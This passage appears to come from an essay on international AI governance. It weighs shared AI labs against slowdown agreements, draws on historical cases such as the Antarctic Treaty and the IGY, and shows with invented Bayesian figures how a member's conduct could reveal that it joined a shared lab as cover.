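Segerie quotes a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, or by 38 percentage points. Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. Using the original figures, a lab that made the agreement one percentage point less likely would add 0.38 points of risk. If its safety research removed only 0.2 points, the lab would increase the risk overall. If the lab instead made the agreement one point more likely, it would remove 0.38 points of risk in addition to any reduction from its research.

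A shared AI lab could help by training inspectors through development work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspectors who only police others will soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and that an agency limited to policing would not attract or keep good scientists. It therefore recommends that the inspecting agency also do development work. But METR's staff found important problems inside Anthropic without building frontier models, so a safety centre might provide enough expertise at lower cost.

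Shared work can also build the trust needed for later limits. Twelve countries that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY, including the US and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, two years after Sputnik. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, and lets each of these countries inspect the others' stations at any time. The treaty is the best evidence that scientific cooperation can lead to binding rules, though the US and the Soviet Union gave up little of military value by agreeing to them.

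People who work with rivals may learn what those rivals are doing, but usually only what the rivals' employers let them discuss. The Soviet Union took part in the IGY but kept the name of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, secret until he died in 1966. American and Chinese researchers in one AI lab would probably learn how skilled their colleagues were, and perhaps which methods no longer interested them, but they would be much less likely to hear about a secret training run. Because EFAI's members are all European, they would learn even less about the leading labs.

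Abecassis and colleagues make a different argument, that frontier models would be "valuable cards" for bridge powers in future negotiations over AI. A government that can build such models has something to offer in exchange for a limit on AI development, but it also has more to lose from one. After spending billions on a lab, its members might prefer rules that applied only to others.

Governments could also pursue both. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, for two institutions that reinforce each other. An inspectorate would monitor computing, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. A joint project would centralise the training of frontier models. The proposal answers the charge of distraction well, but it does so by moving toward a monopoly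 design. A joint lab that coexisted with national labs would help the inspectorate less, because most frontier training would continue elsewhere.

### Telling cover from honest participation

If a country spends more on its national programme after joining a shared lab, that is only weak evidence that it is using the lab as cover. ITER's members kept their national fusion programmes, and most joined partly to improve them. Secrecy and opposition to limits are stronger evidence, because an honest member has less reason for either.

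Suppose an observer starts with a 30% suspicion that a member joined for cover. The invented figures below show how far each discovery alone should raise it:

| What the member does after joining | Likelihood if it wants cover | Likelihood if it is honest | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its national AI budget | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Refuses to tell other members about large national training runs | 80% | 20% | 63% |
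| Cites its membership when it rejects binding limits | 60% | 10% | 72% |

By these standards the US was a mixed case in the IGY, open about its scientific satellite but secretive about the reconnaissance programme the satellite was meant to help. An observer checking only what the US contributed to the IGY would have found nothing wrong. Members of a shared AI lab would therefore need to disclose their national work as well as their contributions to the lab.

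Budgets are more useful if someone records governments' spending plans before the lab opens, so that later spending can be compared with them. If a government had planned to raise national AI spending by 10% a year and raises it by 30% after joining, it should have to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as cheaper electricity or a new supercomputer that was already on order.

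EFAI's members could still do this with little effort. They must settle their contributions before the lab starts work in 2027, and could publish their planned national AI spending for the next five years at the same time. They could also agree to report any national training run above a set size. Mistral might object to revealing its plans to competitors, but its government could report the size and date of a run without describing the method.
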